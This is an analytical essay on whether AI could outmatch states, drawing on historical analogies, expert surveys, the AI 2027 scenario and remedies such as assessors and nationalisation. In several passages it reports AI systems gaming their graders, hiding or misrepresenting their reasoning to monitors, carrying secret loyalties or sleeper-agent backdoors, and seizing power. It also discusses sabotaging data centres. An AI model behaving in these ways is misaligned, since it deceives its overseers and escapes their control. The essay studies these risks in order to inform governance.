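Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. The Spanish had steel, guns and horses, which the Aztecs lacked. Yet in 1520 the Aztecs drove them out of the city and killed hundreds of them. The Spanish won when they returned with tens of thousands of local allies, after smallpox had killed much of the city's population, including its new emperor. Further south, the Mapuche of Chile learned to fight on horseback and kept most of their land until the 1880s.

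The conquest of Mexico shows that a small group can take over an empire if it finds allies among the empire's enemies, and an AI that was good at persuasion might do the same. It does not show that better technology alone can defeat a much larger society. The main difference is that the Aztecs could not threaten Spain itself, so a closer parallel would be a Spanish invasion of a country that could destroy several Spanish cities in reply.

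Davidson uses Britain's industrial lead to estimate that one country could come to produce more than half of the world's output. Britain's share rose eightfold, from 1% to 8%, between 1500 and 1900, but much of that rise came before the Industrial Revolution. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated the share at about 3% in 1700 and 9% in 1870. A threefold rise in American output relative to everyone else's would bring the United States to about half of the world total, barely reaching Davidson's threshold.

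Britain also tried to stop its technology from spreading, banning skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting machinery exports until 1843. Samuel Slater, who had learned the cotton trade in Derbyshire, left anyway in 1789 and helped build America's first successful water-powered spinning mill. Within a century the United States had overtaken Britain in manufacturing. Britain's lead helped it rule about a quarter of the world's people, mostly in places that had not industrialised, but never gave it control over France, Germany or the United States. Those countries had decades to catch up, but the rivals of a fast-moving AI leader might have much less time.

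The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and did not use them to take over the world. Winter-Levy and Lalwani attribute this to ethical and political restraint. Scarcity also mattered, because the country had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948. The monopoly gave it little leverage. The Soviet Union tightened its control of eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin in 1948. It then tested its own bomb in August 1949, using a design that the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies had passed on from the American programme. American intelligence analysts had thought the first Soviet test would most likely come in 1953.

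The American nuclear monopoly is probably the best of the three comparisons, because the rival was another great power with its own scientists. It suggests that a new weapon does not bring domination until its owner has produced it in large numbers, and that four years may be too short for that. An AI that sped up production could shorten the delay. But the American monopoly was unusually easy to understand. Everyone had seen what the bomb could do, and US aircraft detected the Soviet test from its fallout. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* argues that nothing similar is likely to reveal the first superintelligence, and that people may take time to recognise it.

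### The danger of a feared advantage

A country might start a war to prevent a decisive advantage that was never possible. Patell and Guest model this as a choice between war now, which costs the lagging country an amount c, and peace, which risks a larger loss V if the leader later decides to dominate it. If the leader seems restrained today but has a probability p of becoming aggressive once it is strong enough, the lagging country prefers peace only if:

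p ≤ c / V

If domination would be ten times as bad as war, war looks worthwhile to the lagging country once the probability that the leader will seek domination exceeds 10%. If war would be almost as bad as domination, as a nuclear war might be, the lagging country holds back unless it is nearly certain that the leader intends to dominate it. The model assumes that the leader will get a decisive advantage. A lagging country that doubts this, as Delaney does, has even less reason to attack.

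Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that a country would start such a war. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and both leading countries in AI have nuclear weapons. But the United States accepted a serious risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a government that saw a rival's AI improving explosively might do the same. Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war between the United States and China.

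Fear could also make accidents more likely. Horowitz (2026) argues that nuclear powers are more likely to integrate AI in dangerous ways if they doubt that their weapons would survive an attack, and that a conflict could then escalate at machine speed. Pimpale expects these doubts to start before the leader has finished building anything, as rivals expand their arsenals and give themselves less time to decide whether a warning is real.

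## Surveys, forecasts and scenarios

No major expert survey appears to include a question about whether AI will match or exceed the power of a state. The closest questions are about what will happen after AI reaches human level.

### What AI researchers expected in 2023

The largest survey with such questions is AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, conducted in October 2023, before the first reasoning models. It went to people who had published in any of six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022, and 2,778 of them (15%) responded.

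The survey asked respondents to imagine machines that could do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It then asked each of several hundred people one of three questions about the consequences. The table shows the median answers to two of those questions.

| What might follow | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Global technological progress speeds up dramatically, for example tenfold | 20% | 80% |
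| AI becomes vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% | 60% |

The remaining question presented the argument that if AI does nearly all research, including research on AI, the resulting feedback loop "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude ..." within five years. Of the 299 people who answered, 29% thought the argument likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it about an even chance and 47% thought it unlikely.

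The median respondent therefore left a 40% chance that AI would still not be vastly better than people thirty years after overtaking them. This is the closest survey result to a forecast of a plateau. However, the question defined "vastly better" to include AI that was "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper". An AI that did everything slightly better than people at a thousandth of the cost would qualify, so the 60% is not a forecast of superintelligence. Even so, large numbers of cheap copies could greatly increase their owner's power.

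These opinions had hardly changed in seven years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the same medians for 2016, except that the 60% was then 50%. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an older survey, from 2012 and 2013, in which the median forecast gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040 to 2050. Respondents expected superintelligence less than thirty years after that.

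The researchers surveyed in 2023 were badly wrong about AI's progress in mathematics. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a famous open problem. By 2026 AI was proving conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. They seem to have underestimated how much it helps that a computer can check a proof.

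### How much the wording matters

Respondents to the same survey gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but put the even chance of it being able to do every job at 2116. Since jobs consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together. Respondents even expected AI to take longer to replace AI researchers than to outperform people at every task, which ought to include AI research.

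The form of the question also made a large difference. Some people had to name the year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others had to give the probability for particular years, and their answers implied a 50% chance after 34 years.

Wording also caused problems for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of specialists who regularly answer questions about AI. Its first report originally said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, but the question had asked what share of the panel would later choose "rapid" as the best description of events. According to readers' comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute corrected the report after they complained. Panelists also had no option faster than "rapid", so those who expected AI to surpass every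 state would have had to choose the same answer as those who expected much less.

Smaller studies have the same problem. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) what would happen if AI progress became three times as fast. Participants seemed to understand some terms differently.

### What the expert panel expects now

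The panel has an advantage over a single survey because the same people answer the same questions more than once. In April and May 2026, its members estimated how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The table gives the average probabilities from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| AI's importance by 2040 | Comparable to | Experts | Superforecasters |
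|---|---|---|---|
| Level 10 | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |
| Level 9 | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| Level 8 | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| Level 7 or below | Credit cards, at level 7 | 30% | 34.5% |

AI that no country could match would presumably belong at level 10. Electricity, by contrast, made states richer and stronger without threatening to replace them. On this reading, experts think AI will probably not become more powerful than states by 2040, but they take the possibility seriously. But the scale measures AI's effect on society, and AI could transform society while governments still control it.

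Expectations rose over nine months among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. The experts' average went from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

The panel expects human-level AI much later than the AI companies do. It defined AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a professional in the top 10% on at least 90% of the tasks in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050. After accounting for the 20% chance that it does not happen by 2100, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057.

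The panel's shorter-term forecasts have a mixed record. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The improvement was smaller than it appears. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems and that GPT-5.2 solved five, while earlier models had together solved three.

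But the panel has not always been too cautious. In spring 2026, its experts expected METR's time horizon at 80% reliability to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Mythos reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed, which made the forecast look much too low, but in September the figure was still only about three hours.

### AI 2027

Scenarios explain how one event would lead to another, which surveys rarely do, but they usually lack the probabilities that surveys give. The best-known scenario, Kokotajlo and Alexander's *AI 2027*, appeared in April 2025 and follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain.

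| Date in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| Early 2026 | AI agents speed up OpenBrain's programming |
| Mid-2026 | China brings its AI research together in a national project |
| March 2027 | AI takes over programming, and OpenBrain's research goes four times as fast |
| September 2027 | AI surpasses the best human AI researchers, and research goes about fifty times as fast |
| Late 2027 | Researchers find signs that the AI is deceiving them, and the US government must decide whether to slow down |

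In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's AI does the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at 30 times normal speed in March 2027, which is equivalent to 1.5 million people. By September the company has 300,000 AI researchers, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, which is equivalent to 15 million people. The first figure is about half the size of China's research workforce, and the second is larger than the world's. The AI therefore passes the level of a state within six months, at least in research.

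The scenario has two endings. If the United States keeps racing, superintelligent AI gains the trust of governments, builds a robot economy and then kills everyone in 2030 to make room for its own industry. If the United States slows down, researchers build an AI that obeys its owners, and a small group gains lasting control over the world. In both endings, AI gets factories and weapons largely because governments, afraid of falling behind each other, hand them over.

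The scenario depends most on the assumption that AI research accelerates from four to fifty times its normal speed in half a year. For this to happen, AI must quickly learn to choose good experiments as well as write code, and a shortage of chips must not hold the experiments up. Whitfill and Wu could not determine from their data how much such a shortage would matter. If the speed-up stalled at fourfold, OpenBrain would still make rapid progress, but its rivals would have several times longer to respond.

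### How its authors have revised it

Kokotajlo's *AI 2027* states in a footnote that its dates were roughly the ones he and his coauthors thought most likely, but that their median forecasts for AGI were somewhat later when it was published. Their forecasts have since moved in both directions. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034. A few months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with such a system would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

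*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that the world was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. It judged the scenario's account of programming in early 2026 very accurate, but China had not started the national project expected by mid-2026. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

The update also gives a simple way to calculate the date. Let *u* be the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that *u* is now 2, that *u* − 1 doubles every five months, and that *u* would be 20 for an automated coder. The wait is then:

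5 × log₂[(20 − 1) / (2 − 1)] ≈ 21 months

The wait is 13 months if *u* is already 4, as Anthropic's staff believed in April, and 33 months if it is 1.2, the upper end of METR's measurements. All three results depend on the trend continuing, and two of the three inputs are largely guesswork.

The updated model also predicts slower progress in the later stages. It used to assume that AI benefits from new algorithms immediately, but now includes the time needed to train a new AI system with them. This is Ord's point about generation time, and it makes the fastest jumps to superintelligence less likely.

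Their forecasts now explicitly assume that AI advances as fast as is technically possible, so they exclude an imposed stop. The same group explores such a stop in a newer scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. In it, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Superintelligence still arrives, but in 2040, and the economy roughly doubles every year even during the slowdown.

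### A scenario in which AI levels off

In the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, one of five scenarios is called "Plateau". Four things hold AI back:

- Developers run out of high-quality data, and artificial data proves expensive and ineffective.
- AI agents learn to trick the programs that grade them, so they do not master the tasks.
- Companies need years to fit AI into complicated work.
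- Investors lose patience and stop paying for larger data centres.

In one scenario, AI progress has largely levelled off by late 2026, and military analysts no longer expect AI to give any country a decisive advantage. In 2027 the leading company tries to restart progress with a training run five times larger than any before it. In one ending the run disappoints, and AI becomes a cheap and useful tool. In the other it succeeds, rivals copy it within months, and criminals use freely available models to attack businesses and governments.

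The scenario was right that programmers would use AI agents routinely by mid-2026, that the largest training runs would pass 10²⁷ operations, and that AI would learn to cheat its graders. But no broad measure of capability had levelled off by November 2026, and AI's results in hacking and cryptography had made governments more worried about its military uses. The causes could still produce a plateau later, especially the shortage of good data for work that computers cannot grade.

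Even then, AI in this scenario plateaus far below the level of a state, as an assistant that still makes basic mistakes. The second ending also shows how a single discovery might end a technical stop caused by a shortage.

In "Big AI", another of the five scenarios, AI agents still need human supervision, but in one ending a few firms control the agents so completely that even governments cannot challenge the firms. A company might therefore become too powerful for a state to control without building a superintelligence.

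### Individual judgements

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026) reports that he worries about training that rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people. Models are learning to game the grading, and a capable enough model might seize control for similar reasons.

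A successful takeover would give AI more power than any single state, though it might get there by gaining control of existing governments and armies instead of outgrowing them. Christiano knows the technology well and his warning is serious, but it is a personal judgement. "High" is also hard to compare with a survey result, since one person might mean 10% by it and another 60%.

In the same month, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan published the opposing view that institutions will set the pace of change. They and Christiano have seen much the same public evidence, so they disagree mainly about how AI will behave and how quickly people will give it control. There is little data on either question.

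Company leaders have often predicted faster progress than actually occurred. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* recalls Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. It also quotes Amodei's forecast that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. The end of Amodei's forecast period is still a year away, but in Epoch AI's tests of November 2026 no model met the standard of an ordinary employee on any task.

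### Company staff and academics

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025, about AI that improves itself. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, although technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews.

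Eleven people mentioned a shortage of computing power as a possible limit and five mentioned data. One company researcher thought data would determine "the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you", but did not suggest how high it might be. Six worried that power would become concentrated, including a former company researcher who expected that whichever organisation first automated AI research would gain permanent control over AI's future.

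These numbers are weak evidence of what researchers in general think. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 14% agreed to take part. They found most of the invitees through publications and workshops on related subjects, or through personal contacts, so people who already took the idea seriously were probably overrepresented. The 2023 survey reduced this problem by describing its topic vaguely and offering $50. Only 7.6% of its respondents had thought a great deal about when human-level AI would arrive. But people in industry were less likely to respond, so the survey may have missed some of those who knew most about the newest systems.

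Company researchers in the interviews mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company staff can see models before the public does, and some said they had changed their minds after seeing earlier objections proved wrong. They may also be overconfident, because people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies need to persuade investors to keep funding the work. Academics face pressure in the other direction. One doctoral student said that a researcher who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

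## Governing a company whose AI outmatches its government

If an AI company automates its own research, its home government could be the first to face an AI that outmatches government agencies. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, notes that states keep strong powers over markets, infrastructure and firms. But a few companies decide what AI to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it.

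### Cotra's argument

Cotra argues that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already use it to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. Auditors may need it to detect fraud by AI, and armies may need it to fight other armies' AI.

So far, this has not made anyone dependent on a single company. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for about two years, so a government that distrusts one can buy from another. Cotra expects this to change if AI greatly speeds up AI research, because a lead of a few months would then mean much more progress. If research went ten times as fast, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace, roughly the gap between the best models of mid-2024 and late 2026.

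The leading company's AI might be so far ahead that neither ordinary institutions nor rival AI could defend anyone against it. As Cotra puts it, people might have to rely on Claude to protect them from Claude. If the company sold its AI to the government, the army and police would come to depend on it. If that AI secretly served the company's chief executive, it would be as if the government were full of double agents. The company could instead keep the AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

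The double agents are the greater worry, because the government would install them itself. New weapons would need factories and tests, which take time and are hard to hide. Both dangers depend on how much research speeds up. The best estimate in autumn 2026 was that AI was advancing about twice as fast as before, so a three-month lead would equal only about six months of progress at the old pace. A government could probably cope with a lead of that size.

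### How a small group could seize power

Anyone who tries to seize power today needs help from many people who can refuse, including soldiers who reject illegal orders and officials who delay policies they think are unlawful. In *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, an interview by Gultasli, Davidson warns that AI could remove this check, because developers could train it to obey every order. A president might replace much of the civil service with obedient AI, or a chief executive might use millions of AI systems to plan a coup.

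*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three dangers. AI systems might be openly loyal to one leader, such as a head of state who deploys them throughout the army. They might be secretly loyal to someone at a company who trained them to behave normally until they could help that person take power. Or a small group might have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design. Secret loyalties could last a long time, because a model that helps train its successors could pass them on.

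Outsiders might not see a seizure of power coming. Davidson thinks a company could go through an intelligence explosion in secret, because improving software doesn't require building new data centres, which takes months or years and gets noticed by people nearby. The company might also stop selling its best models to free all its chips for research, leaving those models under the control of a few hundred or a few thousand people. His personal estimate is that an intelligence explosion has about a 50% chance of happening within five years.

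These scenarios assume that someone can make a powerful AI reliably obedient. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that researchers have no technical solution for controlling the most advanced systems, drawing on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. An AI that nobody can control would be hard to use in a coup, though it might take power for itself.

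### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic let the US armed forces use Claude, but its contracts ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion, describes how the Pentagon tried to remove these limits. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused, and in early March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

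Anthropic challenged two government designations of it as a supply chain risk, in different courts and under different laws, and got opposite results. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation". In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to keep it from doing national-security work. The government was worried about something close to Cotra's double agents.

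According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026) writes in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

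So far, neither side has made the other give way. The designation shut Anthropic out of new defence contracts, but other agencies could keep using Claude, as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) explains. The Pentagon did not get Claude on its own terms. Anthropic had told the court it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, yet it earned $17 billion in the third quarter.

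The government had more success when it only wanted to stop Anthropic from doing something. For example, its export controls led the company to disable Mythos and Fable 5. Banning the sale of a model is easier than making a company's engineers build the model a government wants.

The Pentagon also found it hard to stop using Claude immediately. Clearinghouse records Anthropic's complaint that the Pentagon barred other contractors from using Claude while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months. The Pentagon could plan to do without Claude because other companies sold models of similar quality. If Claude had been years ahead of those models, removing it would have weakened US forces.

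### Selling every model a company uses

Cotra proposes requiring AI companies to offer for sale any model they use internally. Government agencies and rival companies could then defend themselves with AI as good as the leading company's, and no small group would have exclusive access.

In late 2026, people at the leading AI companies were debating whether to keep future models internal or stop training new ones. Mills reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. One of them, a research version of Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 150 years. Many employees no longer believe such models can be released safely. Sources told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

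OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back. An internal model poses a greater coup risk than a public one, because only the company has it. But selling a model that can break into well-defended networks would also arm criminals and hostile states. A company could compromise by selling it first to the government and other trusted defenders, as OpenAI did with Astra's strongest cyber abilities. This would help protect the government from the company, but it would not help the public if the government misused the model.

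Equal access to a model would not bring equal power. A company that owned most of the chips could run a million copies while its customers could afford a thousand. An inspector would have to know which models the company was running and how many copies of each, which would require its data centre records.

### Training AI to obey the law

Buying the leader's model would not help if every copy was secretly loyal to the company. Cotra therefore also wants companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, so that an AI could refuse an illegal order, as a soldier can. She wants internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly training the models to do otherwise.

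The law allows many things that could help someone take power. The Pentagon asked Anthropic only for lawful uses, so an AI constrained only by the law would have helped with any legal surveillance. Laws can also change. In March 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler's government the power to make laws without parliament's approval, and an AI bound to follow German law would have had to obey those laws.

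Developers could train AI to protect elections and courts even against a new law, but someone would have to choose these exceptions to obeying the law. Governments may not trust a company to choose them. Lawfare reports that in the California case, the US government objected to undisclosed limits in Claude that reflected Anthropic's "private view of morality".

It would also be hard to check that the training had worked. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023, but to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. A tester who did not change the date would have seen nothing wrong. An assessor would therefore need to examine how a company trained its model as well as how the finished model behaved.

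### Keeping several companies level

If several companies had equally capable AI, a government could switch suppliers, as the Pentagon is doing, and use one company's AI to check another's. Cotra doubts this remedy because a close race leaves each company less time to make its AI safe. She also thinks it would be hard to keep the companies' AI equally capable.

A regulator could make the leading company slow down or share its methods, but slowing it down might let a foreign rival overtake it, and sharing would weaken the reason to invest in research. The regulator would also have to measure the gap between companies to within a few months, and keep correcting it if progress was accelerating. Even then, competition might fail as a check. Cotra warns that the AI systems running rival armies might cooperate against the governments they served, because developers are likely to train them in similar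 ways.

### Nationalisation

Government ownership has supporters on both the American left and right. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs should not control it. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) criticises Republicans for supporting federal stakes in private companies. A stake can give a government much less control than full nationalisation, since it could own a tenth of a company and have no say in how the company trained its models.

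Full nationalisation would put the most powerful AI under the control of people voters can remove. A government that owned all the leading companies could also end the race between them and spend more time on safety. But it would no longer have competing companies to turn to, and it might lose many of the engineers. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that calls for political control have accompanied every major revolution in information technology.

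The more serious objection is that nationalisation would concentrate power in the head of government instead. Linch, a reader of Cotra's essay, thinks partial or full nationalisation is more likely than a company overpowering the state, and worries that the president would control whom the AI obeys. The Pentagon dispute partly supports this concern, because if the government had owned Anthropic, no outside company could have refused to allow autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

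Courts might not stop a government from misusing AI. In April the appeals court declined to suspend the Pentagon's decision while the case continued, partly because the United States was at war. A nationalised AI would therefore need its own protections, such as training to refuse illegal orders and inspectors who answer to the legislature.

Britain dealt with a similar problem in the East India Company. In 1772, seven years after gaining the right to tax Bengal, the Company ran short of money. Parliament lent it £1.4 million the next year and imposed rules on how it governed. The Company and its allies fought further control, and in 1783 helped defeat a bill that would have put it under commissioners named by Parliament. A milder law in 1784 created a government board to supervise its political and military affairs. Parliament ended its monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and stopped it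 from trading altogether in 1833. In 1857 many of its own soldiers rebelled, and in 1858 the Crown took over its territory and army.

Britain's takeover of the East India Company took 85 years, and it worked because the Company always depended on Britain. Its directors lived in London, its charter came from Parliament and its army was months away by sea. An AI company would also depend on its home government at first, but its most powerful asset could be running inside that government's offices. The Company's history also supports the objection to nationalisation, since for most people in India the takeover replaced one unaccountable ruler with another.

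### Outside assessors and Anthropic's bill

Each of these remedies needs someone who can see inside the companies. Davidson's first choice is transparency, which would let governments refuse to buy from a company that seemed unsafe. In October 2026 Anthropic went further than it had before by giving six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that METR will publish its risk assessments, and that Anthropic had signed a White House accord pledging AI developers to work with outside evaluators. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors.

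Amodei has compared such assessors to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot withdraw its supervisors' legal powers. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke all of its authority. METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of the companies' employees.

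Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and say which of them depended on the missing evidence. A government inspector bound to secrecy could see such evidence and act on it without publishing it.

Anthropic's proposed law would give the government a limited role. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) describes a confidential draft the company had been circulating in Congress. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that part. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress.

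Requiring proof in court protects companies from a president who wants to punish them, a threat Anthropic has reason to fear. But the company would hold most of the evidence, and courts are slow. The appeals court took 200 days to rule on Anthropic's petition, even on an accelerated schedule. If AI compressed ten years of progress into one, as Davidson thinks possible, about five and a half years of progress would happen in that time.

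How regulators define a catastrophe also matters. Anthropic proposed that they should block a model only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Ackerman attacks this proposal and implies that it permits hurting 50 people, but it is a threshold for government action. Still, a test based only on casualties would miss a company that was taking control of a government without violence.

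### Which remedies have to come first

Most of the remedies work only if the government can enforce them, so they have to be in place before a company's AI becomes more powerful than the state.

| Remedy | What has to happen first | Would it still work afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Selling internal models | The government buys the model and enough chips to run it | Yes, while the company keeps supplying its latest model |
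| Training AI to obey the law | Developers find a reliable method, and assessors check it | Yes, if the training worked |
| Keeping companies level | A regulator stops any one company from pulling ahead | Only while they stay level and do not cooperate against the state |
| Nationalisation | The government takes control of the models and data centres | Only if the company and its AI comply |
| Outside assessors | The law gives them access and the power to act | Probably not, since the AI could deceive them |

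Training AI to obey the law is the only remedy here that does not depend on someone else staying strong enough to enforce it. It is also the hardest to fix if it fails. If nobody noticed the failure until the AI was more powerful than the state, the government might be unable to make the company retrain the AI, or to make the AI accept retraining.

A government would not lose all its powers at once. Even if the AI were far better than any state at research and hacking, police could still switch off its data centres. The government would keep this power until the company could defend itself, or until the army, hospitals and tax offices could not work without the AI.

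Governments could keep that option open by making sure essential services can run without the leading company's AI. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, suggests that governments themselves hold the *weights* (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of the models they use. No supplier could then withdraw a model or change it remotely. The best freely available models are some months behind the leading companies' models, which matters little now but could matter a great deal if progress sped up tenfold. A government could instead require the leading company to hand over a copy of its latest weights, but any secret loyalty in the original would also be in the copy.

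## Deterrence and agreements between states

A government can inspect, regulate or nationalise AI companies only where its own laws apply. If it banned AI that no state could match, someone abroad could still build it. The country could then fall under the power of the AI's foreign owners, or suffer with everyone else if they lost control of it.

Rivals might therefore act before a leader pulled ahead. Their decision would depend partly on which of the doctrines described by Amadori and colleagues they believed. Rivals who believed the dominance doctrine would want to stop the leader before it could overpower them. So would rivals who believed the extinction doctrine, which holds that the AI would escape control and wipe out or permanently disempower humanity. The replacement doctrine holds that AI will take over much of people's work without upsetting the military balance, so rivals who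 believed it could wait.

Hendrycks and colleagues note that in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered such an attack to cripple China's nuclear programme. It decided not to attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to use this danger to create stability. If every government expected its rivals to disable any attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence, none would have much reason to try. The three writers call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

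A rival would start by spying on the project. It could then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or power stations, and then use missiles, though Hendrycks and colleagues think that would probably be unnecessary. Burying a data centre would offer only limited protection, because hackers and disloyal staff could still get in. Construction would also take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

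To keep the standoff stable, governments would make clear in advance how they would respond to one another, and build large data centres far from cities. They could also use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, and they could leave alone the data centres that only serve customers.

One weakness in the comparison with nuclear weapons is that sabotage has to stop a project before it succeeds, while nuclear retaliation still punishes an attacker if it comes a day late. A rival planning sabotage must therefore know how far the project has got. Hendrycks and his coauthors think one undiscovered flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging program Slack would be enough to spy on most AI companies. But reading a company's messages may not reveal how close it is to superintelligence. Even METR's staff, with deep access to Anthropic, had no decisive evidence of what was speeding up Anthropic's research.

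It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Companies automate AI research gradually, without an event as unmistakable as a nuclear explosion. A rival that waited until AI did all of the research might act too late, while one that acted once AI did half of it would need a way to measure that share. The leader could also advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that anyone would go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. If leaders share that doubt, they will find the threat of missiles hard to believe, and deterrence will depend on cyberattacks, which may not work. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, which helps saboteurs hide secret attacks, but an attack that looks like bad luck deters nobody. A government might also blame a rival for a real accident.

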